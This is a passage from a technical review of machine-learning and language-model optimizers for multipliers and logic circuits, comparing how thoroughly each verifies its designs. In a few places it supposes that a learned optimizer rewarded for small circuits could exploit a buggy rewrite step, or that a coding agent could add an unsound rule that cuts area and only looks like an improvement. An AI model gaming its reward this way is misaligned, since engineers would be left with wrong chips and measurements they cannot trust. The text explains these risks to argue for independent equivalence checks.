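Zuo and colleagues gave each learned search 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). RL-MUL 2.0 completed about 650 rounds of four designs each, and the original system completed about 450 rounds of one design each. The researchers tested 8- and 16-bit multipliers, synthesized with open-source tools and the Nangate45 library. They report up to 10.0% less area and up to 12.5% less delay than a Wallace tree, but they calculated these percentages by dividing the saving by the new value. Dividing by the old value, as is usual, gives savings of 9.1% in area (from 427 to 388 square micrometres) and 11.1% in delay (from 1.267 to 1.126 nanoseconds).

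The researchers then built the multipliers into processing arrays like those in AI chips. The reported savings fell to at most 6.0% in area and 11.5% in delay, or 5.7% and 10.4% by the usual method. They also searched for units that multiply two numbers and add a third. The third number enters the tree as another row, so V starts at a × b + c and the compressors preserve that value as before. The reported savings were larger for these units, up to 13.4% in area and 15.6% in delay.

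A Wallace tree is a weak baseline. GOMIL, a method from 2021, finds better trees by integer linear programming. For 16-bit multipliers with ordinary partial products, RL-MUL 2.0 achieved a minimum delay 7.4% lower than GOMIL's but a minimum area only 0.6% lower. After resynthesis with a commercial tool, its minimum delay was only 2.1% lower than GOMIL's at 8 bits and 0.7% lower at 16 bits. Zuo and colleagues did not include the commercial tool's own multiplier in this comparison.

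The parallel training seems to have saved time more than it improved the circuits. In the 2023 experiments, the original RL-MUL ran for 3,000 steps, so it evaluated about as many designs as RL-MUL 2.0 did in 10,000 seconds. In all four test cases, the original's smallest multipliers were as small as the newer system's or slightly smaller, and its fastest were about 1% to 2% slower.

### Why the researchers still check

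Before synthesis, Zuo and colleagues verified the multipliers that RL-MUL 2.0 generated. Yosys converted each multiplier's source code into an AIG in AIGER format, and ABC's combinational equivalence checking command, cec, compared this AIG with a reference multiplier. The paper gives no running times for these checks and does not mention whether any design failed. The 2023 paper on the original RL-MUL reports no functional check.

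As with prefix graphs, the proof covers the abstract design but not the code that turns it into gates. The matrix of compressor counts doesn't specify how the compressors are wired. A separate program, EasyMAC, writes the source code, and a bug in it could affect every design, however careful the search. Zuo and colleagues extended EasyMAC to handle units that multiply and add, as well as a new way of generating partial products, and this new code is a likely place for mistakes.

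A wiring error can also leave all the counts legal. Suppose the code generator sends the carry from the fours column back to the fours instead of to the eights. In the one-stage tree, every column would still end with one or two bits, so neither the mask nor the repair procedure would detect the error. The carry would be worth 4 instead of 8, and 7 × 7 would come out as 45. The circuit would still be correct for the 54 of 64 possible input pairs where this carry is 0, but an equivalence check would find one of the ten it gets wrong.

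Errors can also arise before the first compressor. Half of the multiplier designs in the RL-MUL experiments use Booth encoding, which reads one of the numbers in overlapping groups of three bits and turns each group into a digit from −2 to 2. This roughly halves the number of rows, but negative digits require extra correction bits. If the generator left one out, V would start at the wrong value and the tree would preserve the error. The argument about compressors also would not cover an error in the final-stage adder.

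A compressor tree is hard to check separately from the rest of the multiplier. The two trees for 7 × 7 produce different rows, 31 and 18 or 23 and 26. Both pairs sum to 49, but a checker that compared the rows would reject a correct tree. Giacomotto, an engineer at the chip company Ampere Computing, points out that even reordering the bits in a column changes the rows. The outputs agree again only after the final-stage adder, and by then the logic can be too deep for the equivalence engines inside synthesis tools. Since these tools make only changes they can prove equivalent, he argues that designers must choose a good order before synthesis. This is a reason to search for compressor trees separately, but the check still has to cover the whole multiplier.

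### Other ways to search

RL-MUL varies the number of compressors and wires each column by a fixed rule. *DOMAC* (Xue, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the compressors and their stages from a classic tree, then selects which bit goes to which compressor input and which library cell implements each compressor. The wiring matters because some inputs of a 3:2 compressor have shorter paths to the outputs than others, and a bit that arrives late should go to one of these.

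DOMAC treats these choices as if they were the weights of a neural network. For each column and stage it has a matrix M, in which M[u, v] is the probability that bit u goes to input v. The expected arrival time at input v is then

AT(v) = Σᵤ M[u, v]·AT(u).

Because the values are continuous, DOMAC can improve all the choices together in small steps by gradient descent, as CircuitVAE does. After 300 rounds, it converts the probabilities into wires using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the most probable assignment that pairs every bit with exactly one input. Choosing the most likely input for each bit separately could send two bits to the same input and leave another empty, which would break the invariant.

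Xue and colleagues report multipliers with up to 6.5% less delay and up to 25% less area than those from a commercial Synopsys library. Their search took under 30 minutes. They argue that the wiring cannot affect correctness, because the order of addition does not matter. They report no functional check of the finished circuits.

AC-Refiner searches over both the compressors in each column and stage and the final-stage adder. It uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. A second network predicts the cost of the emerging design and steers it towards a target. The result must satisfy strict rules. If a column holds V bits at some stage, for example, its f 3:2 compressors and h 2:2 compressors must satisfy

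3f + 2h ≤ V,

since they cannot use more bits than there are. The model learns such rules only approximately, so a repair procedure corrects the remaining violations. At 64 bits, the trees needed seven repair steps on average. Xue and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder, the type of network that CircuitVAE uses for adders. Its 16-bit trees needed 3,757 steps on average, and the paper gives no successful result for it at 32 or 64 bits. Compressor trees seem to be much harder to repair than prefix graphs.

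AC-Refiner's multipliers had up to 15% less delay and up to 10% less area than those from Lai and colleagues' system, with the same number of synthesis runs. Inside a processing array, however, the advantage in minimum delay was 4.4% at 16 bits and only 0.4% at 8 bits. The team used RevSCA-2.0, a tool based on algebra, to formally verify both its own multipliers and those from the competing methods, which makes the comparison fairer.

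OptiMult, described in *Multiplier Optimization via E-Graph Rewriting* (Wanna, Coward and colleagues, 2023), searches for better multiplier designs without machine learning, and its search includes the inside of the compressors. It starts with a simple multiplier and applies rules such as "replace a + b + c with a full adder". It stores the results in an e-graph, a data structure that holds many equivalent versions of an expression. Applying a rule adds a new version without deleting the old one, so an early choice doesn't block a better one later. Finally, it picks the version with the lowest estimated delay.

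For a 3-bit multiplier of p and q, OptiMult found a component that computes 2p₂q₂ + p₂q₁ + p₁q₂. If p₂q₁ and p₁q₂ are both 1, then p₂q₂ is also 1, because p₂ and q₂ are both 1. Standard compressors treat the three bits as unrelated and compute their highest output bit as the AND of all three. The new component leaves p₂q₂ out of that AND and produces its two highest bits after two gates instead of three. RL-MUL could not produce this circuit because it represents a design only by its counts of standard compressors.

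This freedom makes the e-graph grow very quickly. OptiMult's 3-bit multiplier was 8.5% faster than the one from a commercial synthesis tool, but the 5-bit version was only about 2% faster and could be up to 45% larger. OptiMult did better on squarers, which multiply a number by itself and therefore contain many identical partial products. A 5-bit squarer was 46% faster and an 8-bit one was 21% faster.

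Wanna and colleagues verified all their multipliers with a commercial equivalence checker, although every rewrite is supposed to preserve the function. This was wise because one of their rules is correct only if the circuit discards the carry out of a row. The rule replaces a row of n copies of a bit a with a row of n ones plus the inverse of a. When a is 0, the new expression equals 2ⁿ instead of 0, so a program that applied the rule where the carry is kept would produce a wrong multiplier.

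| Optimizer | What it varies | Reported check |
|---|---|---|
| RL-MUL | compressor counts in each column | none |
| RL-MUL 2.0 | compressor counts in each column | ABC's cec, against a reference multiplier |
| DOMAC | wiring between compressors, and their cells | none |
| AC-Refiner | compressors in each column and stage, and the final-stage adder | RevSCA-2.0 |
| OptiMult | logic expressions, through rewrite rules | commercial equivalence checker |

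Researchers disagree about how much further these searches can improve multipliers. Giacomotto considers synthesis tools already close to optimal for ordinary standalone multipliers, which seems to conflict with DOMAC's savings over a commercial library. DOMAC's tests used an old 45-nanometre cell library, so the savings may be smaller in current manufacturing. Giacomotto expects larger improvements in circuits that add several products together, an operation AI chips perform constantly. A tool that reads a plain description of such a sum may give each product its own final-stage adder. A single compressor tree can instead combine the partial products of all the multiplications, so the circuit needs only one final-stage adder. The invariant still holds, with V equal to the whole sum of products, but the checker must handle a larger circuit than it would for a single multiplier.

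## Learned search over general logic

Most of the logic on a chip is outside adders and multipliers. Controllers, decoders and lookup functions have no regular structure like a prefix graph or compressor tree, whose legality rules keep every proposal correct. Some learned optimizers for this logic only choose the order in which a conventional tool applies small function-preserving changes. Others build new circuits from truth tables, and these circuits can be wrong unless the system excludes or repairs errors.

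### Choosing the order of safe steps

The following rewriting step shrinks an AIG that computes ab + acd:

```
Before                          After
n1 = a AND b                    n2 = c AND d
n2 = c AND d                    m1 = (NOT b) AND (NOT n2)
n3 = a AND n2                   F  = a AND (NOT m1)
n4 = (NOT n1) AND (NOT n3)
F  = NOT n4
```

The step replaces the part of the circuit that computes F from a, b and n2. Both versions output 1 exactly when a is 1 and at least one of b and n2 is 1, which an eight-row truth table confirms. The rest of the circuit therefore receives the same values as before, and the circuit has three AND gates instead of four. If another part of the circuit also used n1, that gate would have to stay and the step would not reduce the number of gates.

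Synthesis tools such as ABC offer several kinds of step. Rewriting replaces small pieces of the circuit, as described above. Refactoring takes a larger piece, writes its function as a formula and factors the formula from scratch. Resubstitution rebuilds a gate's output from other gates already in the circuit, so some of the gates that fed it are no longer needed. Balancing regroups chains of ANDs to reduce the number of levels, for example by turning a(b(cd)), which has three levels, into (ab)(cd), which has two.

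Each step changes which gates later steps can share, so the order matters. Engineers call a sequence of steps a synthesis recipe. ABC's best-known recipe, resyn2, applies the same ten balancing, rewriting and refactoring steps to every circuit, but a different order may suit a particular circuit better. With nine kinds of step there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ recipes of length 20, far too many to try, so researchers have trained programs to choose recipes.

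Such a program outputs only the name of the next step and perhaps some settings, and the synthesis tool carries out the step. If every step preserves the function, the final circuit is equivalent to the first, whatever the order of the steps. A badly trained program may then produce a circuit that is too large or too slow, but the circuit will still compute the same function.

This guarantee depends on the steps having no bugs, and some have had them. Tang, Liu and colleagues report in their slides, *AI-Assisted AIG Optimization for IWLS 2026 Programming Contest* (2026), that they fixed "non-equivalence bugs" in mockturtle, an open-source synthesis library. Learning could make such a bug more harmful, because a program rewarded for small circuits would learn to choose a step that wrongly deletes gates. The finished circuit therefore still needs an equivalence check. The guarantee also does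 not cover systems like Yu and Ren's, in which language models edit the steps themselves.

DRiLLS (2020) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to pick the steps. BOiLS (2022) used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the recipes tried so far and uses it to select the next one. AlphaSyn (2023) used Monte Carlo tree search. *Towards Next-Generation Logic Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes T-Net, which combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm. Its agent chooses one of nine ABC steps, and the settings for it, based on the current circuit. When the agent stops finding improvements, the system resets most of its neural network and resumes from the best circuit so far. The evolutionary algorithm maintains a varied population of good circuits so that the search doesn't depend on a single starting point.

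The starting circuits, which came from a neural network, averaged 263 AND gates over 18 test functions. Resyn2 reduced the average to 230, and T-Net's much longer search reduced it to 83. A fixed recipe evidently leaves much room for improvement, although some of the improvement can come from simply running the tool for longer. *IWLS 2025 Competition on Boolean Circuit Synthesis* (2025) reports that one circuit improved only after more than 4,500 calls to ABC. Tang and colleagues' 2026 entry used an evolutionary algorithm published in 2025, which changes circuits by running synthesis tools on them and keeps those on the Pareto front of size and levels. The learned part is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates which option works well in each situation without planning ahead.

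### Circuits trained as neural networks

A recipe can only transform an existing circuit. Google DeepMind tried to learn the circuit itself, using what it called circuit neural networks. The units in these networks are logic gates, and training determines which wires connect them, whereas training an ordinary neural network adjusts the strength of the connections between simple units.

As in DOMAC, training adjusts probabilities rather than definite wires, so the gates must also accept values between 0 and 1. In the usual version, which Wang and colleagues describe, an AND gate with inputs a and b computes the product ab, a NAND gate computes 1 − ab, and both formulas give the right answer when a and b are 0 or 1. Each gate input starts as a blend of all the signals it could connect to:

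input = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ,

where the s values are the signals and the p values are probabilities that add up to 1. The rows of the truth table serve as training examples, and gradient descent adjusts the probabilities to bring the outputs closer to the table. At the end, each gate input keeps only its most probable wire. If an input is 70% signal s₁ and 30% signal s₂, and these are 1 and 0, its value changes from 0.7 to 1. The finished circuit can therefore make errors even if the blended network seemed almost right.

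Here the network trains on every possible input and has to fit all of them perfectly, whereas the usual goal in machine learning is good results on unseen examples.

DeepMind tested the approach in the 2023 programming contest of the International Workshop on Logic & Synthesis (IWLS), which gives each team the complete truth tables of 100 functions and rewards the smallest circuits. According to Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023), the company won with the best solution on 82% of the problems. It combined circuit neural networks with simulated annealing, so the result is not due to the networks alone. DeepMind's post doesn't describe how the team checked its circuits, but the truth tables are small enough to compare in full.

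DeepMind did not release its code, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of the method. Their version produced incorrect circuits for 14 of 16 functions, and its accuracy varied by up to 14.5% with the random starting values. DeepMind's version was presumably better tuned. Wang and colleagues found that outputs tended to connect to gates near the inputs, because these shortcuts reduce the error fastest early in training. In one case, about two thirds of the gates were unused.

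T-Net discourages these shortcuts, gives more weight to rows that the network still gets wrong, and uses a network that is wide near the inputs and narrow near the outputs, like most real circuits. It also splits large truth tables. For any input x, a function f can be written as

f = x·f₁ + x′·f₀,

where f₁ is the function with x fixed at 1 and f₀ is the function with x fixed at 0. T-Net learns f₁ and f₀ together as two outputs of one circuit, which halves the number of rows and lets the two share gates. When the researchers split a function with 12 inputs in this way on two of its inputs, the number of wrong output bits fell from 49 to 0 and the number of gates from 613 to 374.

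These changes made most of the circuits exactly right. One circuit still had a single wrong bit among 12,288, and another had 12 among 229,376. Neither is usable, even though both are 99.99% accurate. A separate repair step corrects such errors before the search over recipes begins.

### Repairing a circuit that is partly right

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Graph Structured Programs for Circuit Generation with Large Language Models*, describe a repair that works for any circuit, however wrong. Let F be the wanted function and G the function that the proposed circuit computes. There are always two functions A and B for which

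F = (G + A)·B.

A adds the 1s that G is missing, and B removes the extra 1s in G. Suitable functions exist. For example, A can be 1 in exactly the rows where F is 1 and G is 0, and B can be 0 in exactly the rows where F is 0 and G is 1. The formula then equals F for all four combinations of F and G. Conventional tools can build circuits for A and B from their truth tables.

Repairing a faulty netlist can add more gates than the error saved. Netlist 3, the faulty six-gate circuit from the first example of a truth table, outputs 0 instead of 1 when abcd is 0111. It never outputs 1 where it should output 0, so B can be left out. A must be 1 in row 0111 and may also be 1 in row 1111, where the output is already 1, so A = bcd is enough. The netlist already computes bc, so the repair takes one AND gate and one OR gate. The repaired netlist is correct but has eight gates, while the two netlists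 that were already correct have six and seven.

In CircuitEvo, a system by Bai and colleagues, a language model writes circuits as short programs with one line per gate. The system starts with a population of correct circuits, which it obtains by splitting the truth table on different inputs and applying conventional synthesis to the halves. It then prompts the language model either to combine two of these circuits or to modify one. Before repairing a new circuit, it measures the accuracy of the first line alone, then of the first two lines, and so on, and keeps the most accurate beginning. This discards gates that would only make the repair larger. The smallest repaired circuits form the next population.

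All of CircuitEvo's circuits for 16 test functions were exactly correct. When the researchers removed the repair and selected only for small size, accuracy fell to between 60.6% and 86.4% on seven of the eight functions they tested. In one case, a 2-gate circuit that got 70.1% of the output bits right replaced a 139-gate circuit.

CircuitEvo's circuits were on average 6.74% smaller than those from the best competing method before further optimization, though they were slightly larger on two functions. The language model contributed part of this gain, since replacing it with a rule-based genetic program made the circuits 1% to 22% larger.

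### Excluding wrong gates in advance

*Circuit Transformer* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes repair unnecessary by preventing the model from completing a wrong circuit. It uses a mask like the one PrefixGPT uses for adders, but for any function given as a truth table. The model writes a circuit as a sequence of tokens, from the output back to the inputs. Each token fills an open place in the circuit with an input, an inverted input, an AND gate or a NAND gate, and each gate creates two new open places.

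An open place has the value "unknown". The system computes the value of the unfinished circuit for every row of the truth table, using the rule that an AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 even if its other input is unknown. A token is legal if, after it is added, every row's output is either correct or still unknown.

Suppose the wanted function of a, b and c is 1 only for the inputs 001 and 111. The first token can't be c, because the output would be 1 for 011. The other inputs and their inverses also fail in some row, so only AND and NAND are legal. If the model chooses AND, it must next fill one of the gate's two inputs:

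- a is illegal, because the output would be 0 for 001.
- NOT a is illegal, because the output would be 0 for 111.
- b and NOT b fail in the same two rows.
- NOT c is illegal, because the output would be 0 for both.
- c is legal, because it forces the output to 0 only where c is 0, and the wanted output is 0 in all those rows.
- AND and NAND are legal, because they leave every row unknown.

The model then chooses among the legal tokens according to its learned probabilities. It never reaches a dead end, because each open place feeds only one gate and can still become any function of the inputs. Any row that is still unknown can therefore come out right.

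This method has two drawbacks. The system has to evaluate the unfinished circuit on every row of the truth table, which is practical for 8 inputs but not for 64. Each place also feeds only one gate, so the model must write out a shared gate again every time the circuit uses it. This can make the sequence very long, although the system later merges gates that compute the same function.

Li and colleagues trained the model to imitate resyn2's results on random circuits with eight inputs and two outputs, from a collection of 15 million. They tested it on 10,240 new random circuits and on 10,240 small pieces of circuits from the 2023 IWLS benchmarks. For comparison, they trained an ordinary transformer without the mask and let it keep the 128 most promising sequences at each step.

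| Method | Random circuits: failures | Random circuits: average gates | Benchmark pieces: failures | Benchmark pieces: average gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without mask | 1.71% | 14.86 | 4.24% | 17.12 |
| Circuit Transformer | 1.14% | 14.79 | 4.76% | 17.17 |
| Circuit Transformer with tree search | 0.17% | 13.73 | 2.63% | 16.73 |
| resyn2 | none reported | 14.56 | none reported | 16.82 |

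The first two methods fail at similar rates but in different ways. Nearly all of the ordinary transformer's failures were complete circuits that computed the wrong function, which only a check would reveal. The Circuit Transformer failed only when it reached its 200-token limit with places still open, and an unfinished circuit is easy to recognize.

With tree search, the model beat the recipe it had learned from by 5.7% on random circuits but by only 0.5% on the benchmark pieces. Real circuits seem to have less room for improvement at this scale. In the related paper *Logic Synthesis with Generative Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had difficulty even training a good model on pieces of real circuits, probably because the optimized versions differed so little from the originals.

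That paper turns the Circuit Transformer into a rewriting step for large circuits. The model can handle only about 30 AND gates at once, so the system cuts a large circuit into pieces and replaces them one at a time. The pieces can have eight inputs and several outputs, whereas classic rewriting uses at most four inputs and one output. The system also rewards the model for reusing gates that already exist elsewhere in the circuit, so it can choose a larger replacement that adds fewer new gates.

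### Stopping only at an exact match

*ShortCircuit* (Tsaras, Grosnit and colleagues, 2024) builds circuits in the opposite direction, from the inputs to the output. It represents every gate by its full truth table, which for eight inputs is a list of 256 bits. At each step, a transformer compares the truth tables of the existing gates with the target and chooses two signals, each plain or inverted, to join with a new AND gate. The search succeeds only when the new gate's truth table equals the target or its inverse. Every circuit it reports as finished is therefore correct, but it may reach its gate limit before finding one.

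The researchers first trained the model to reproduce small circuits, gate by gate, then improved it with a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. A finished circuit earned a reward of 1. An unfinished one earned a penalty that grew with the number of truth-table rows in which its last gate's output differed from the target or the target's inverse, whichever was closer. The smaller penalty for near misses helps the model learn but can't make the system accept a wrong circuit.

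With a limit of 30 gates, ShortCircuit succeeded on 98% of 500 test functions and took about 1.8 seconds for each. More search raised the success rate only a little, from 92.2% when the model took its first choice at every step to 98.6% with 256 simulations per step, which took 106 seconds per function. The test functions came from the same 20 benchmark circuits as the training data, so the model might do worse on unfamiliar logic.

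Tsaras and colleagues emphasize that ShortCircuit's circuits were 18.62% smaller than ABC's, but this compares them with the circuits ABC first derives from truth tables, before any optimization. After ABC had also run resyn2, ShortCircuit's advantage was 0.26%. The researchers also ran resyn2 on the original circuit pieces from which they had taken the test functions, and the results averaged 9.37 gates, compared with 9.44 for ShortCircuit.

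### What the contests suggest about learning

The IWLS contests are a harder test, because many teams work on the same functions for months. Wang and colleagues compared T-Net with earlier contest entries on 18 functions. DeepMind's winning circuits from 2023 averaged 88 gates, and T-Net's averaged 83. Both learned systems were only slightly ahead of a team from TU Wien, which relied mainly on conventional methods and averaged 94 gates in the 2023 contest.

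In 2024 the organizers used the same functions again, and a team without a trained model won. Averkov, Belova and colleagues (2024), in *Cirbo*, an account of the open-source circuit tool they used, report that they reduced the best circuits from 2023 by 12% on average. The largest reduction was 83%, in a format that counts an XOR as a single gate. The reductions in ordinary AIGs were also large for some functions:

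| Function | Best AIG in 2023 (gates) | Cirbo team in 2024 (gates) |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division | 1,182 | 250 |
| Square of a 12-bit number | 1,319 | 476 |
| Division | 317 | 176 |
| Square root | 239 | 176 |
| Majority of 15 bits | 68 | 68 |
| Neuron from a neural network | 653 | 588 |

For the arithmetic functions, the team turned a known algorithm into a circuit and then minimized it. Their divider uses long division, finding the answer one bit at a time by testing whether the shifted divisor still fits into the remainder. A single chain of full adders performs both the comparison and the subtraction. To minimize a circuit, Cirbo takes a small piece and uses a SAT solver to check whether a smaller circuit could compute the same function. If so, it replaces the piece with the smaller circuit and continues. For example, this removes one of the 12 gates from a standard circuit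 that counts the ones among five bits.

The neural searches started from truth tables and missed structure that the Cirbo team could exploit once it knew what the functions were. The gains were much smaller where nobody could identify a simple structure. Averkov and colleagues give results in the XOR format for five neuron functions, and on four of them their circuits were only about 1% smaller than the best from 2023. The result shows that DeepMind's contest-winning circuits were far from optimal on some familiar arithmetic. It does not show that conventional methods would win from an equal start, because the Cirbo team had an extra year and could start from known circuits.

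Recognizing the function has become a large part of the competition. In 2025 the organizers set 200 functions, and the third-place team spent much of its three months identifying them. In one method, the team split a function's input bits into two numbers, used these as a pixel's coordinates, and coloured the pixel according to the output. It could then recognize some functions from the picture. The team also used two other minimization tools, CIOPS and eSLIM, to simplify some circuits by up to 40%.

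For the 2026 contest, Tang and colleagues used AI agents to identify the functions behind the truth tables. An agent studies a table and proposes a description, such as "sine of a 16-bit floating-point number". An equivalence check compares the description with the table, and if they differ, the agent tries again. The agents identified exponentials, logarithms, number conversions, small multipliers and dividers, among others. They also found regularities in the last 20 functions, though the team still labels these families "unknown".

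A correct description can still lead to a poor circuit, so other agents rewrote each one in several ways in Verilog, a hardware description language, and the system checked every version by simulation before synthesis. For one sine function, a version based on a quarter of the wave led to a circuit with 174,563 gates and 114 levels. A version that divided the inputs into ranges needed 44,043 gates and 66 levels, and one based on a shared decision diagram needed 46,265 gates but only 29 levels.

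## Language models that rewrite circuits and synthesis tools

Most recent optimizers built on language models edit source code, usually in Verilog. Code at the register-transfer level (RTL) describes a circuit by its operations, such as additions and comparisons, and by the registers that hold results between clock ticks. An optimizer that edits this code can change the algorithm, for example by starting two calculations in parallel and choosing between their results later, which a synthesis recipe can't do. But free-form code has no legality rule like a prefix graph's, so almost any edit can alter the circuit's function, and correctness depends entirely on the equivalence check.

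Suppose a circuit must output the average of two 8-bit numbers a and b, rounded down. Here are two ways to write it:

```
Version 1                       Version 2
wire [8:0] s = a + b;           assign y = (a + b) >> 1;
assign y = s[8:1];
```

Both versions seem to add the numbers and halve the result. In version 1 the sum has nine bits, which leaves room for the final carry. In version 2, a, b and y all have eight bits, so Verilog's rules give the sum only eight, and it loses the final carry. For 200 and 100, version 1 outputs 150 and version 2 outputs 22. Version 2 is wrong for 32,640 of the 65,536 input pairs. It also needs less logic, since it never computes the final carry, so a tool that ranks circuits by estimated size would rank it higher. Version 2 would pass a test that used only numbers below 128.

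### AlphaEvolve's circuits in Google's chips

AlphaEvolve is a general system for improving programs. Gemini language models propose changes to code, automated evaluators run and score the results, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which earlier programs to give the models next. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system removed unnecessary bits from the Verilog code of a highly optimized arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google integrated the change into an upcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its AI chip.

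A bit is unnecessary if it can never affect the output. For example, the product of two 8-bit numbers always fits into 16 bits, so a 17th bit would always be 0. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the change was correct. Synthesis tools that run later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the edit may have made little difference to the finished chip.

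Google DeepMind writes that such a proposal "must pass robust verification methods" but doesn't say whether these include an equivalence proof, simulation or both. The method matters because some bits are unnecessary only if the rest of the chip never sends the circuit certain inputs. An equivalence check of the circuit alone would reject the removal of such bits, and engineers would have to verify separately that those inputs never occur. The company also doesn't give the area or power saved.

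A year later, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for TPU design. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes one proposed circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs. He does not say what the circuit does, how much it saves or how Google checked it. Google Cloud, which offers the system to businesses, mentions "more efficient arithmetic circuits" but gives no details.

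An equivalence proof is especially useful for a counterintuitive circuit because it lets engineers accept the circuit without understanding why it works. Google very probably had such a proof, since errors in silicon are extremely expensive to correct. These accounts are evidence that Google trusted the circuits, but they don't let outsiders judge how strong the checks were.

### The four phases of RTLScout

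Arnold and colleagues describe the search and the checks in Huawei's RTLScout in much more detail. Their main example is the 16-bit floating-point multiplier whose area and delay illustrated a Pareto front earlier.

In phase 1, a language model rewrites the algorithm. It writes in Spire, a hardware language embedded in Python, and a program converts the result to Verilog. The model can call an evaluation tool, which returns any errors, the number of failed tests, the design's area, delay and power, and its slowest path. After 30 steps the run ends, and the model summarizes what worked and what failed. Later runs receive this summary, and most also start from one of the best designs so far.

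In phase 2, the model can also mark parts of the circuit for ABC to optimize, with a separate goal for each part. For example, it might set small area as the goal for logic that is not on the slowest path, where a little extra delay does not slow the circuit as a whole.

During both phases, the model leaves multiplication and addition as the plain operators * and +, because carry logic is easy to get wrong. Phase 3 replaces the operators with classic designs from a verified library. This phase covers every combination of five ways of summing partial products, six final-stage adders, two kinds of full adder and three delay targets, for 180 synthesis runs per design. Phase 4 runs deepsyn, an intensive randomized search in ABC, on each of the 14 best results 50 times for 20 minutes.

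The four phases reduced the smallest area by 34% and the lowest delay by 38%, though in different designs. Arnold and colleagues also ran some of the phases separately:

| Phases | Smallest area (µm²) | Lowest delay (ps) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 116 | 1,530 |
| Library of arithmetic designs only (phase 3) | 109 | 1,339 |
| deepsyn only (phase 4) | 89 | 1,000 |
| Rewriting and library (phases 1 and 3) | 98 | 1,083 |
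| Phases 1 to 3 | 81 | 949 |
| All four phases | 77 | 949 |

Much of the gain was possible without a language model. With the same computing time as phase 4, deepsyn alone reached an area of 89 square micrometres and a delay of 1,000 picoseconds for less than $10. The full system cost about $65, mostly in language-model fees, and its best designs were a further 13% smaller and 5% faster.

The language model contributed more on a larger circuit, which multiplies 16 pairs of numbers and adds the products. The full system reduced the circuit's delay by 37%, from 5,307 to 3,351 picoseconds. With equal computing time, the best design deepsyn found alone had a delay of 5,518 picoseconds, slower than the original. A tool that rearranges gates probably can't find a better algorithm for a circuit like this.

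### How thoroughly RTLScout checks its circuits

As the first section mentioned, Arnold and colleagues checked some circuits more thoroughly than others:

| Circuit | Inputs tested for each candidate | Check of the final designs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point multiplier | about 18.9 million pairs | simulation of all 2³² pairs |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | 16 million pairs | no further check reported |
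| Unit that sums 16 products | 2 million | no further check reported |
| 12 rewriting problems | at least 10,000 | equivalence checking |
| 2 rewriting problems with 32-bit multipliers | at least 10,000 | simulation of a million inputs |

The exhaustive check of the 16-bit multiplier ran on the finished gates, so it also covered any errors that the synthesis tools had introduced. All the verification took 10.3 processor-core hours and cost 41 cents, less than 1% of the total. During the search, the model received the number of tests that each unsuccessful candidate had failed, which could help it repair the design. But the system recorded a design as the best so far only if it passed every test.

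The rewriting problems come from RTLRewriter, an earlier system that also uses language models. RTLScout's circuits had on average 25.8% fewer cells than RTLRewriter's, but equivalence proofs seem to be missing where the savings were largest. Two of the 14 starting designs have about 12,000 and 15,000 cells, and the rest have at most 1,500. The two large designs are almost certainly the two multipliers, and they account for roughly four fifths of the cells RTLScout removed across all 14. A million tests would probably reveal most wiring mistakes in a multiplier but could miss a rare fault.

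### Agents that edit the synthesis tool

Yu and Ren let language models edit ABC itself, so an improvement could benefit every circuit the tool later processes. Their version of ABC has 1.2 million lines of C code in more than 4,000 files. A planning agent decides what to change, and three coding agents work on separate parts of the program: synthesis recipe selection, AIG optimization and technology mapping. All four agents use Claude Sonnet 4.5. People wrote the initial instructions and then intervened only if more than ten attempts in a row failed.

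Each cycle has the same order:

1. A coding agent edits its part of the program and corrects it until it compiles.
2. The new version synthesizes the benchmark circuits.
3. ABC's equivalence-checking commands, cec and dsat, compare every result with the original circuit. If any result differs, the cycle ends and the planning agent receives the error.
4. If all the results are equivalent, the system runs eight different synthesis procedures and measures area and delay.
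5. The system keeps changes that help and undoes those that do harm.

For benchmarks that contain registers, the checker compares the logic that feeds each register. This is enough because the agents don't move registers or change what they store.

The system runs the equivalence check before the measurements to prevent the false improvements described earlier. For example, an agent might add a rule that merges two gates whenever their outputs agree in a short simulation. Some of these outputs would differ on other inputs, so the rule would delete logic that the circuit needs. Without the check, the system would keep the rule because it reduces area, and later cycles would build on it. Yu and Ren also found the check efficient, since more than 90% of the tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) went into versions of the code that worked correctly.

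The best version improved the average result by 8.3% over a starting version that already included several published research extensions. Changes to recipes alone gave 3.8%, changes to AIG optimization 4.3% and changes to mapping 1.2%. The language models cost about $2,400 in total, including about $1,400 for the initial study of the code and $60 to $80 for each later cycle. The agents were good at adjusting thresholds and combining existing methods, but when they tried entirely new algorithms, the code more often failed to compile, crashed or produced wrong circuits. The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar circuits, because Yu and Ren seem to have measured it on the same benchmarks that guided the agents.

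These checks do not prove that the new tool is correct. If T(c) is the circuit that the tool produces from c, the checks establish that

T(c) is equivalent to c for every benchmark circuit c,

while a proof of the tool would have to cover every possible circuit. A faulty rule could survive if it applied only to a pattern of gates that none of the benchmarks contains. An engineer who uses the tool can guard against this by checking each new result against its source, provided that the checker is one the agents could not alter. An error in the tool would then waste some time but would not reach a chip.

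### Proving edits to large designs

A similar sequence of steps is possible when the language model edits the design instead of the tool. In *CktEvo*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 11 open-source designs, including processors, memory controllers and a neural-network engine. The smallest has 611 lines of Verilog, and the largest has 12,285 lines spread over many modules. A program traces the slowest paths and largest modules back to particular lines of code, and a language model proposes edits to them. To be accepted, an edit must pass Formality, a commercial equivalence checker from Synopsys. Most edits are local, so the checker has to compare only a few modules each time.

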